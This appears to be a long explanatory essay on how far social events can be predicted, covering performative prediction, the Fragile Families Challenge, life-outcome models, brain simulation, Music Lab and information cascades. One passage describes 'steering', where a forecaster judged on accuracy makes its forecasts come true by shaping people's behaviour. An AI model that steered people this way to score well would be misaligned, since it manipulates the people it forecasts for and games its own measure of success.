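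Real voters may switch to the party that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or to the one that is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong these effects are.

### What the forecaster has to know

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the example only half believed it and reacted half as strongly, the correct figure would be 58.3% instead of 57.1%. More computation does not reveal how much people trust a forecaster, but polls and past elections might.

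A correct forecast may also not exist for more complicated predictions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets where people are uncertain about the future. He found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In other cases there are several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes between "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and bank customers who withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers may all withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money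 in it, and it survives. Both forecasts would be correct, so the forecaster cannot learn which to publish by studying the bank more closely. Palacio-Vera concludes that in such cases making a correct public forecast depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster.

### Strong reactions and sudden jumps

Correcting a forecast repeatedly works only when people react weakly enough. Suppose the party's supporters are more sensitive, so that

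$$R(p) = 0.60 - 1.5(p - 0.50).$$

A forecast of 54% would now be correct. But a forecaster who starts with 60% and keeps replacing the forecast with the resulting vote gets 45%, then 67.5%, then about 34%. Each correction multiplies the distance from the correct figure by 1.5, whereas in the first election each correction multiplied it by 0.4.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved a general version of this result in 2020. They called the problem performative prediction, and considered machine-learning models that make predictions about many people and change their behaviour. For example, a bank's method of assessing loan applicants affects what applicants report about themselves. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which changes their behaviour again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner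 give the condition under which retraining always reaches a stable model:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people react to a change in the model, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on how the bank measures errors. If it uses the squared error, $\beta/\gamma$ is 1 and the condition is the same as in the elections, where a change in the forecast has to move the outcome by less than the change itself.

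When reactions are stronger, a stable forecast for a single number is still easy to find if the forecaster knows the reaction function. In the second election, the forecaster could calculate that 50% is too low and 55% too high, try 52.5%, and keep halving the gap. Finding stable values for many interacting forecasts can be extremely hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone, and computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one in general games.

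A hypercomputer could solve such a problem if it had a formula for people's reactions, because finding an approximate answer is a finite calculation. Its advantage would be much smaller if it had to learn the reactions by trying out models, because each trial takes as long as people take to react. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, whatever method the forecaster uses.

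When people's reactions jump suddenly, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the party gets 58% if the published forecast is 55% or less, but complacent supporters stay at home and it gets only 52% if the forecast is any higher. Every forecast up to 55% is then too low and every higher one is too high, so none is correct, just as no announcement was correct for the contrary lamp. If supporters instead became complacent at different forecast levels, spread evenly between 50% and 60%, the party's share would fall gradually from 58% to 52% as the forecast rose, and a forecast of 55% would be correct.

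In large groups, differences between people may smooth out many jumps in how outcomes respond to a forecast, but a rule that applies to everyone can create one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In Wisconsin public schools, students' actual chance of graduating jumped at the cut-off.

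Farina and Perdomo show that a forecaster can still reach a kind of stability by choosing at random between several models. In their proof, the forecaster uses a learning method whose total error over time is nearly as small as that of the best single model in hindsight, then picks at random from the models the method produced. On average, no single model would have predicted the resulting data noticeably better. The result holds however people react, and the forecaster doesn't need to know their reactions in advance.

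A forecast that is stable in this sense can still be inaccurate. In the election with the jump, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 55% or 55.1%. The party would get 58% in the first case and 52% in the second, so the average result would be 55%, almost exactly the average forecast, but each forecast would be wrong by about three points.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a more extreme example. If the published chance $p$ of an event is 50% or less, the true chance becomes $p$ plus one percentage point, and if $p$ is higher, it becomes $p$ minus one point. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is right on average and can pass very demanding statistical tests. But the event then happens about half the time, and the forecast doesn't help predict when. If the forecaster published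 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the forecast would be right in 99% of cases.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing errors "steering" and the first "learning". A video service can improve its predictions of what people will watch by understanding their tastes better, or by showing the predicted videos so prominently that people click on them. A forecaster judged only on accuracy has a reason to do both. How far it can steer people depends on how many see and act on its forecasts, and more computing power alone would not give it an audience.

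## The course of one person's life

Economic forecasters predict totals, in which the unusual choices of individuals largely cancel out. That doesn't happen in a forecast about one person, but institutions make such forecasts constantly. Banks predict who will repay a loan, judges predict who will turn up for trial, and social workers predict which children are in danger. When sociologists organised a large test of how accurate such predictions can be, the results were much worse than they had expected.

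### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict the same six outcomes from the same data. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the birth and again when the child was about 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and recorded the condition of the home and neighbourhood. Social scientists had already used the data in more than 750 published articles.

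The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. About 73% of the entries were blank, partly because families missed interviews and many questions applied only to some people. For half of the families, the teams also received the outcomes at age 15, so that they could learn how these related to the earlier records. They then had to predict the outcomes that the organisers withheld for the other half. This was easier than real forecasting, because someone working when the children were nine would have had no results from age 15 to learn from.

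The organisers scored each set of predictions by its R-squared on families that the teams had not seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome among the families the teams had learned from. Predicting that average for every family scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best scores.

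| Outcome at age 15 | How the study measured it | Best R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Caregiver's answers to 11 questions, such as whether anyone went hungry | 0.23 |
| Grade point average (GPA) | Child's report of recent grades in four subjects | 0.19 |
| Grit | Child's agreement with four statements, such as "I am a hard worker" | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Eviction | Whether the family had lost its home for not paying the rent or mortgage | 0.03 to 0.06 |
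| Layoff | Whether the caregiver's employer had laid them off | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Job training | Whether the caregiver had taken part in job training | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Even the score of 0.19 is a small improvement on predicting the average GPA for every child. On the GPA scale of 1 to 4, that method would typically have missed by about 0.65 of a point, and the best model typically missed by 0.59. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) reports predictions at most 20% better than the average.

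For rare events, though, a forecast with a low R-squared can still be useful. About 6% of the families had lost their homes. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a tenth of the families a 20% risk of eviction and the rest a 4.4% risk. The R-squared is just under 0.04, as low as the real models' scores, although the first group is four and a half times as likely to be evicted. A charity could use that forecast to decide whom to help first. But four out of five families in the high-risk group would keep their homes, so the forecast would be a poor guide to what would happen to any one of them.

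Modern machine learning with thousands of variables did little better than a very simple model. The organisers ran a regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or something close to it at age 9. This model scored only slightly below the winners and beat many of the teams. Some of the complex models fit the families they were trained on almost perfectly but scored close to 0 on the others.

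The teams also made similar mistakes. Their methods ranged from regression to neural networks, but for every outcome the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to what actually happened. Combining the predictions hardly helped. Every team did well on many of the children and badly on the same few, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said that the results had greatly surprised him. He suspected that no method would do much better with the same data.

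### Forty families

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families, held to find out what the models had missed. The researchers focused on school grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades and so could not steer the conversation towards explaining the gap between them.

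They divide squared prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the spread of grades among children with the same values for all 12,942 variables, and learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and those children's average grade.

The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the last questions were asked, when the children were 9. The model predicted a GPA of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella. Her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's GPA at 15 was 1.50. Charles, a pupil at an online school, had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and reported 1.75. During the term his reported GPA covered, he was attending school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

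Other facts existed by age 9, but the study had not recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, and she reported 3.75. The study had recorded the relevant fact about Hennessey, but too crudely. At nine she was asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model treated her like every other child who had chosen that answer and predicted 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

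The interviewers heard these stories after the event, which makes the explanations look more certain than they are. Many children lose a parent without failing at school, and a model with data about Bella's father could have lowered its prediction only by the average effect of such a loss. Forty interviews from a sample weighted towards extreme cases also cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source.

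Learning error arises because the study has too few children for so many variables. If each variable had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible childhoods, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to estimate the average outcome for each childhood from children whose childhoods were only partly similar. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

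The 160 teams all learned from the same families, only 1,165 of which had a recorded GPA, so they could have made the same learning errors. Their agreement therefore does not show which kind of error was larger.

### More people, better questions or more computing

More data can mean more people or more facts about each person, and Lundberg and colleagues explain that the effects differ. More people would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. In an ordinary regression with $k$ normally distributed variables and $n$ people, learning error is about

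$$\frac{k}{n-k-1}$$

times the irreducible error. For four variables and 1,165 children, that is 0.3%. For 500 variables it is 75%, which could easily outweigh whatever the extra variables revealed. Machine-learning methods reduce the problem by ignoring or playing down most variables, but they cannot remove it. With a hundred times as many children, 500 variables would add only 0.4%.

Better questions would reduce irreducible error, but each new question also gives the model more to learn. The interviews did not identify a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he doubted there was "some magical 13,001st variable". He was less sure how much data from a million times as many families might help.

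Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that such results don't show how predictable lives are, because irreducible error depends on what the forecaster has measured. They point to newer kinds of data, including government records and essays children write about themselves. Measuring the outcome better would also help. The study used Charles's grades from a single bad term, and his average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction.

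Yan and Rahal are right that no one can know how much error better data might remove. But they define truly random error as whatever would remain after a perfect choice of measurements from everything in the universe. If the laws of physics are deterministic, perhaps none would remain, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has to collect the measurements before the child turns 15. How far ahead the forecast reaches also matters. As they note, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

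A hypercomputer with the same records could try every possible model and make the best use of the data. This would reduce learning error but not eliminate it, because there are only 1,165 sets of grades to learn from. The hypercomputer still could not distinguish Bella from another nine-year-old with the same answers.

A superintelligence might do better by using knowledge from outside the study. Lundberg and colleagues say that enough expert knowledge could make up for a shortage of cases, although they see no evidence that anyone has it. A superintelligence could also easily hold long conversations with every family and keep in touch with them. If it heard about the death of Bella's father in the month it happened, it could revise its forecast of her grades for the next term, but it could not have made that forecast when she was nine.

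Government registers cover more people and require no interviews. Denmark's registers record the jobs, pay, addresses and medical diagnoses of a population of about six million. In 2023 Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a neural network that processes the events of a person's life much as a language model processes the words of a text. From records up to the end of 2015, it predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. In a test group in which half the people had died, it was right about 78% of the time and did better than older methods.

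In a normal population of that age, far fewer than half die within four years. If 150 out of 10,000 die and the model is right for 78% of both those who die and those who survive, it flags 117 people who die and 2,167 who survive. Only about one in twenty of the people it flags will die. That is useful for deciding whom to invite for a check-up, but it is not accurate enough to predict individual deaths.

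Later models also give probabilities. In 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues published Delphi-2M, a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain. It estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases about as well as existing models that each cover one disease, and it worked on records from 1.9 million Danes without further training.

A Dutch contest called PreFer, launched in 2024, uses both a detailed survey and population registers. Teams had to use data from before 2021 to predict which adults of childbearing age would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The registers cover many more people, but the survey includes information that no register records, such as whether someone wants a child. Yan and Rahal point out that predicting whether someone will have a child leaves a different amount of error from predicting when.

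### Routines and laboratory choices

People's daily movements are much easier to predict than the course of their lives. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of mobile-phone records from 50,000 people, using the nearest phone mast to locate each person each hour. A typical person visited dozens of places, but someone who knew their past movements would have had only about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about where they would be in the next hour. That is slightly less than the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely places.

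From this uncertainty, written $S$, and the number of places $N$, the researchers calculated the highest possible success rate $\Pi$ for any method:

$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1).$$

$H(\Pi)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the forecast is right, and the last term accounts for the other places the person might be if it is wrong. For 0.8 bits and 64 places, $\Pi$ is about 93%. This is a theoretical upper limit for a forecaster who knows only the person's past locations. A forecaster who could also read the person's diary might do better.

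The limit is high because people spend most hours at home or at work and are usually still there an hour later. In 2017 Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard used location records from about 600 people in Copenhagen to estimate how predictable each person's next destination was, leaving out the hours spent staying put, and the limit fell to about 71%. A forecaster can be right 93% of the time and still miss every unusual journey, including those made on the day someone leaves a job or a marriage.

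Choices in psychology experiments are partly predictable. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had designed for the task. It also predicted choices well in some kinds of experiment that were not in its training data.

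Critics doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. He also noted that it could give reaction times of a thousandth of a second. Wei Liu and Nai Ding altered or removed the instructions for several of the experiments and found that it often still predicted the original participants' choices well. Centaur may have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat a choice.

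A forecaster can use these patterns without understanding anyone's mind, but they may not carry over to situations where no record of similar answers exists. The experiments also offer a few clearly stated options and take place in one sitting, so a death in the family or a move to the basement cannot affect the choice.

### Simulating a brain

All these methods observe people from outside. A superintelligence might instead scan someone's brain and simulate it to see what they would do. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from Heninger's research group AI Impacts, claims that even a copy as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original brain within about a second. This is because the time errors take to grow about 2.7-fold, called the Lyapunov time, is typically less than a second in chaotic networks of neurons.

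The prediction horizon depends on the accuracy of the scan as well as the Lyapunov time. By the horizon formula, a scan accurate to one part in a million would allow a forecast of about 14 Lyapunov times, which is 14 seconds if the Lyapunov time is one second and 1.4 seconds if it is a tenth of a second. The claim of one second is therefore only a rough estimate, but a much longer forecast would need an absurdly precise scan. With a Lyapunov time of one second, errors would grow in an hour by a factor of $e^{3600}$, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

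Experiments suggest that small disturbances spread in the brain. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues found that one extra electrical pulse, or spike, from a neuron in a rat's cortex led to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons connected to it. They concluded that the exact timing of spikes there was too noisy to carry much information, and that the cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire. The noise makes every spike harder to predict, but reliance on firing rates would make behaviour easier to predict, since averages are less sensitive to one stray spike.

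Other evidence suggests that neurons can be very reliable. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave neurons in slices of rat cortex the same fluctuating input, and the neurons fired at nearly the same times, to within about a thousandth of a second. Two copies of a brain may similarly stay in step for longer if they receive the same sensory input than if they receive none. AI Impacts accepts that neurons can behave chaotically or regularly depending on their input, and that researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain.

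Attempts to simulate brains do not settle the question. Biologists have known the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but by 2023 no one had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because of a lack of money, so the failure is weak evidence about chaos. Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain range from $10^{11}$ operations a second to $10^{43}$ for a model that tracks the movement of its molecules. A hypercomputer could run a model at either end of this range, but it would still need a scan of the brain to start from.

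After the simulation lost track of the real brain, it could still show what that person typically does. AI Impacts compares this to using past weather to describe a normal July, and adds that someone who knows people well may predict them better than a detailed simulation could. It also warns that the odds of a person behaving in a given way might themselves change chaotically. But people have stable memories, skills and preferences, which must survive the constant noise in their neurons. A simulation that reproduced these traits could correctly answer a question about the person's childhood, even if none of its spikes matched those in the real brain.

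### Quantum states that no one can copy

Scott Aaronson suggested a deeper obstacle in his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. His argument starts from the no-cloning theorem, which rules out a machine that can copy any unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine can copy a horizontally polarised photon, $H$, and a vertically polarised one, $V$. A photon polarised at 45 degrees is an equal combination of the two, $(H+V)/\sqrt2$. Quantum theory requires the machine to treat the combination as the sum of its parts, so the machine turns it into

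$$\frac{HH+VV}{\sqrt2},$$

whereas two true copies would be

$$\frac{HH+HV+VH+VV}{2}.$$

The machine has made an entangled pair instead of two copies. Measuring the photon first does not help, because one measurement cannot reveal an unknown polarisation and usually changes it.

Aaronson asks whether the brain magnifies such quantum states into decisions. A tiny channel opening in a neuron's wall might determine whether the neuron fires, and that firing might decide a close choice. If the channel's opening depended on an unknown quantum state, no scanner could record that state well enough to build an exact copy of the person. With ordinary quantum chance, a forecaster who knew the state could still calculate the exact odds. But Aaronson speculates that some of the relevant states might have survived undisturbed since the early universe, so no one could calculate even the odds.

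He presents this as a possibility that evidence could refute. A computer chip works the same way whatever its individual electrons are doing, so a copy of its 0s and 1s is enough to predict what it will do. If neuroscientists found a similar level of description in the brain, a scan at that level would be enough to predict behaviour without the quantum states. AI Impacts reports that practically all neuroscientists believe a model without quantum mechanics could capture everything in the brain that matters for behaviour, though it doubts this itself.

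The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in the brain would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to play a part in thought. This is a strong objection to theories that the brain is a quantum computer, but not to Aaronson's idea, which requires only the magnification of small events. However, no one has shown that any decision depends on a quantum state that cannot be copied. Heat also jostles the molecules in neurons, and predictions from a scan that could not track them would miss details of the brain's future well before the no-cloning theorem mattered.

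A forecaster can predict habits without a brain scan. Song and colleagues used only phone records, and the four-variable model, which used facts from a questionnaire, did almost as well as the best of the 160 teams. A scan might reveal more about a decision someone is still struggling with. But if the choice is so close that a few stray neural spikes could tip it, even a very good scan would leave the forecaster with odds near 50%.

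## Which songs become hits

Unusual individual choices cancel out in a total only if people choose independently. When people copy one another, a few early choices can spread through the whole group. Books, films and music sell partly because people copy one another, and the companies that sell them have a poor record of predicting hits. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on an album by the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in its first three months.

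The publishers may have misjudged the book, or its qualities may not have been enough to determine its sales. To find out which, someone would have to release the same book in several copies of the world. Matthew Salganik, who later helped to run the Fragile Families Challenge, did something close to this with songs.

### Eight worlds with the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, that offered free music to 14,341 people, most of them young Americans. Visitors could listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs. The researchers chose bands that almost no one knew. They showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognised any of the bands.

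A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. A computer assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors, and every song started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random order and then with each world's songs listed from the most to the least downloaded.

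The download counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. According to Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, the coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with a random order, and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight with a sorted list. In the sorted experiment, it was 0.19 among visitors who saw no counts.

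The counts also made the winners harder to predict. For each song, the researchers measured the difference in market share between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds. Luck would produce some difference even if no one copied anyone, so they made the same comparison between two random halves of the visitors who saw no counts. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Sorting the list increased the differences between worlds by about 50%, although the statistical evidence for that increase is a little weaker than researchers usually require.

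The songs chosen most often by people who saw no download counts rarely did badly, and those chosen least often rarely did well. The others could rank almost anywhere. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, mentions a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

Music Lab is stronger evidence that hits are hard to predict than any list of surprising hits and flops. In the ordinary market each song has only one history, so people can always claim that a hit succeeded because it was what the public wanted. In Music Lab, eight separate groups from the same kind of public chose among the same 48 songs, and the winners differed between groups. Even perfect knowledge of the songs' quality and the public's average taste would have produced the same forecast for every group, so that forecast could not have been right for all of them.

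Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted experiment, using two worlds with counts, with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international than the earlier, largely teenage participants. The counts again increased inequality and unpredictability, but the songs ranked differently. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but now came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The older visitors also listened to twice as many songs each, and their worlds seem to have differed less. Salganik and Watts suspect that appealing songs are less likely to go unnoticed when people try more songs.

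A song's average rank across the eight worlds was almost the same in the random-order and sorted experiments (correlation 0.93). A record company that could run many trial worlds with the right listeners could therefore forecast well how a song usually does, but the song's one real release could still turn out differently.

### Why a bigger crowd does not help

Each sorted world had about 1,000 downloads, or only about 21 for an average song. If people chose independently, a market with a hundred times as many visitors would have gaps in market share about ten times smaller, but the gaps don't shrink this way when people copy each other.

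In a simple model of how songs become popular, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each colour is a song, and each draw is a visitor who is more likely to choose the song that more earlier visitors chose. The share of red balls always settles down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%. Two urns will therefore usually settle at different shares, and more draws won't bring those shares together.

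The urn's final share of red is unpredictable mainly at the start, and waiting improves the forecast while studying the balls does not. If the urn holds ten balls and six are red, the final share has a 95% chance of lying between 30% and 86%. If it holds 100 balls and 60 are red, the range is 50% to 69%.

Real songs differ in appeal, so Music Lab was less random than the urn. But the differences between its worlds levelled off long before the last visitors arrived, and Salganik and Watts think more visitors would probably not have changed the result.

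### When it is sensible to copy

People in Music Lab may have copied others because they took popularity as a sign of quality. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it reasons perfectly.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to buy a new gadget, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 60% of the time. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not why.

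1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their signal.
2. The second person can work out the first person's signal from that choice. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. Suppose both have bought the gadget, and the third person's signal is bad. The first purchase certainly reflected a good signal, and the second probably did. Taking all this together, the third person should think the gadget has a 53% chance of being good, and should buy it.

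The third person would have bought the gadget whatever their signal was, so their purchase gives the fourth person no new information. The fourth person therefore also buys whatever their own signal is, and so does everyone after that. This is called an information cascade, and in one, a million buyers are no better evidence than the first two. If the first two people make different choices, those choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

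Let $p$ be the chance that a signal is right. Each pair of people starts a cascade on the wrong choice with probability $(1-p)(2-p)/2$, and leaves the matter open with probability $p(1-p)$. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

| | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First two people start a cascade on the right choice | 48% | 59.5% |
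| First two people start a cascade on the wrong choice | 28% | 19.5% |
| No cascade after two people | 24% | 21% |
| Crowd ends up with the wrong choice | 37% | 25% |
| One person using only their own signal is wrong | 40% | 30% |

When people don't announce their signals, a crowd of any size does only slightly better than one person acting alone. If 100 people whose signals were each right 60% of the time announced them and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

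Knowing whether the gadget is good would therefore help a forecaster little. A superintelligence that was certain the gadget was good could predict only a 63% chance that the crowd would buy it. Its expected log loss would be 0.95 bits, only slightly less than the 1 bit of a forecaster who knew nothing. But if it watched the first two people decide, it would know the outcome for certain in 76% of cases.

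Cascades are also fragile. Because so little evidence supports them, one trustworthy public review with the opposite verdict would make people use their own signals again. Someone with much better information could also break the cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of such models and notes that watching others can either pool a crowd's information efficiently or block learning completely. Music Lab was more complicated than the model, because visitors had different tastes and could listen before they downloaded.

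### Watching a photo spread

Social networks are much larger than Music Lab was, and researchers can follow millions of posts on them. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and shared at least five times. They used "cascade" more loosely, to mean any chain of people sharing a post.

Predictions of which posts will become very popular are hard to test, because almost none do, and a forecaster who always says "no" is nearly always right. Cheng and colleagues instead used a photo's first five shares to predict whether it would reach ten. About half of the photos did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their best model was right 79.5% of the time.

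Nearly all of that success came from measuring how fast the photos spread. A model that used only the timing of the shares and views was right 78% of the time. One that used only the content, such as whether the photo showed food or had a cheerful caption, was right 55.8% of the time. The software that analyzed the photos was crude, and a modern AI model would analyze them far better. But the same photo could spread very differently when different people posted it, and no analysis of the photo could explain that difference. Cheng and colleagues could still pick out the most successful copy after seeing the early shares of each.

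They also found that photos became more predictable as they spread. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. But predicting one doubling is much easier than predicting a hit. Going from five shares to about 5,000 takes ten doublings, and a photo with an 80% chance of doubling each time would have only an 11% chance of doubling all ten times.

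Forecasts made before anyone has shared a post are worse. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) reports an attempt to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using an unprecedented amount of data about the users, the content and the users' past success. The best models explained less than half of the variance in how widely the posts spread. The study also used a simple mathematical model to estimate the best accuracy possible. In the model, forecasts could be much better only if all posts were of the same quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Slight differences in quality, or a little uncertainty about it, lowered the best possible accuracy to roughly what the real models had achieved.

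If each share of a post leads on average to 0.9 further shares, one share leads to an average total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ shares, counting itself. If the post is slightly better and the figure is 0.95, the average total is 20. A forecaster who cannot tell 0.9 from 0.95 can therefore be wrong about the average total by a factor of two.

Even a forecaster who knows that the figure is exactly 0.9 cannot accurately predict how many shares will follow from a single one. If the number of further shares each one prompts follows the Poisson distribution, the usual law for independent rare events, the total averages 10 with a standard deviation of 30. For a celebrity whose followers immediately share the post 10,000 times, the luck largely averages out. The total is 100,000 give or take 3,000, and uncertainty about quality matters much more than luck. This may partly explain why Cheng and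 colleagues' model was right more than 80% of the time for photos from companies, brands and celebrities, and slightly less than 70% for those from ordinary users.

Waiting helps with both problems. The celebrity's 10,000 shares would lead to about 9,000 more in the next round, give or take 95. Someone who counted those could estimate the average number of new shares per share, 0.9, to within about 0.01, and the final total to within about 10%.

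### Chance or missing data

Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that success in such markets is unpredictable to some degree "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The claim is right about information on the songs and on the public as a whole, which was the same in all eight worlds. It is too strong if it also covers information about each visitor, because the worlds contained different people, who had different tastes and arrived in a different order. A being that knew all of this in advance might have predicted the winner in each world.

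Simulations show the same thing. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, simulated people who adopt a new behaviour once enough of their contacts have done so. Facts that could be measured before the behaviour started to spread explained, on average, between 32% and 46% of the variance in how far it spread, depending on the type of network. Yet once the network and the first adopters were set, a fixed rule determined the rest. Anyone who also knew every person's threshold could calculate the exact result on an ordinary computer.

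As far as anyone can tell, the limit in these markets is mostly missing data, not quantum chance or a lack of computing power. These data are unusually hard to collect before a song's release, because a superintelligence would need to know who will hear the song in the first few days, in what order, in what mood, and whom they will tell. It would have to predict these things for individual people, and an error about an early listener can grow as others copy that listener. A platform that records every view could obtain much of this information within hours of the release, which is why forecasts improve so quickly after that.

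A superintelligence might simulate the audience instead. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, filled a simple artificial network with users whose posts a language model wrote. A small elite gained most of the influence even though no algorithm recommended posts. The simulation reproduced the statistical pattern of inequality in real networks, but this does not show that it could predict the real winners.

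Simulated crowds sometimes have predictable favourites. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired copies of a language model at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on one name, and some names won much more often than others, even when a single copy showed no preference at the start. Running a simulation like this many times could show which outcomes a crowd tends towards. But if a song's success varies as widely as it did in Music Lab, even a perfect simulation would produce many different outcomes, and the forecaster would not know which one would happen.

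### Who controls the list

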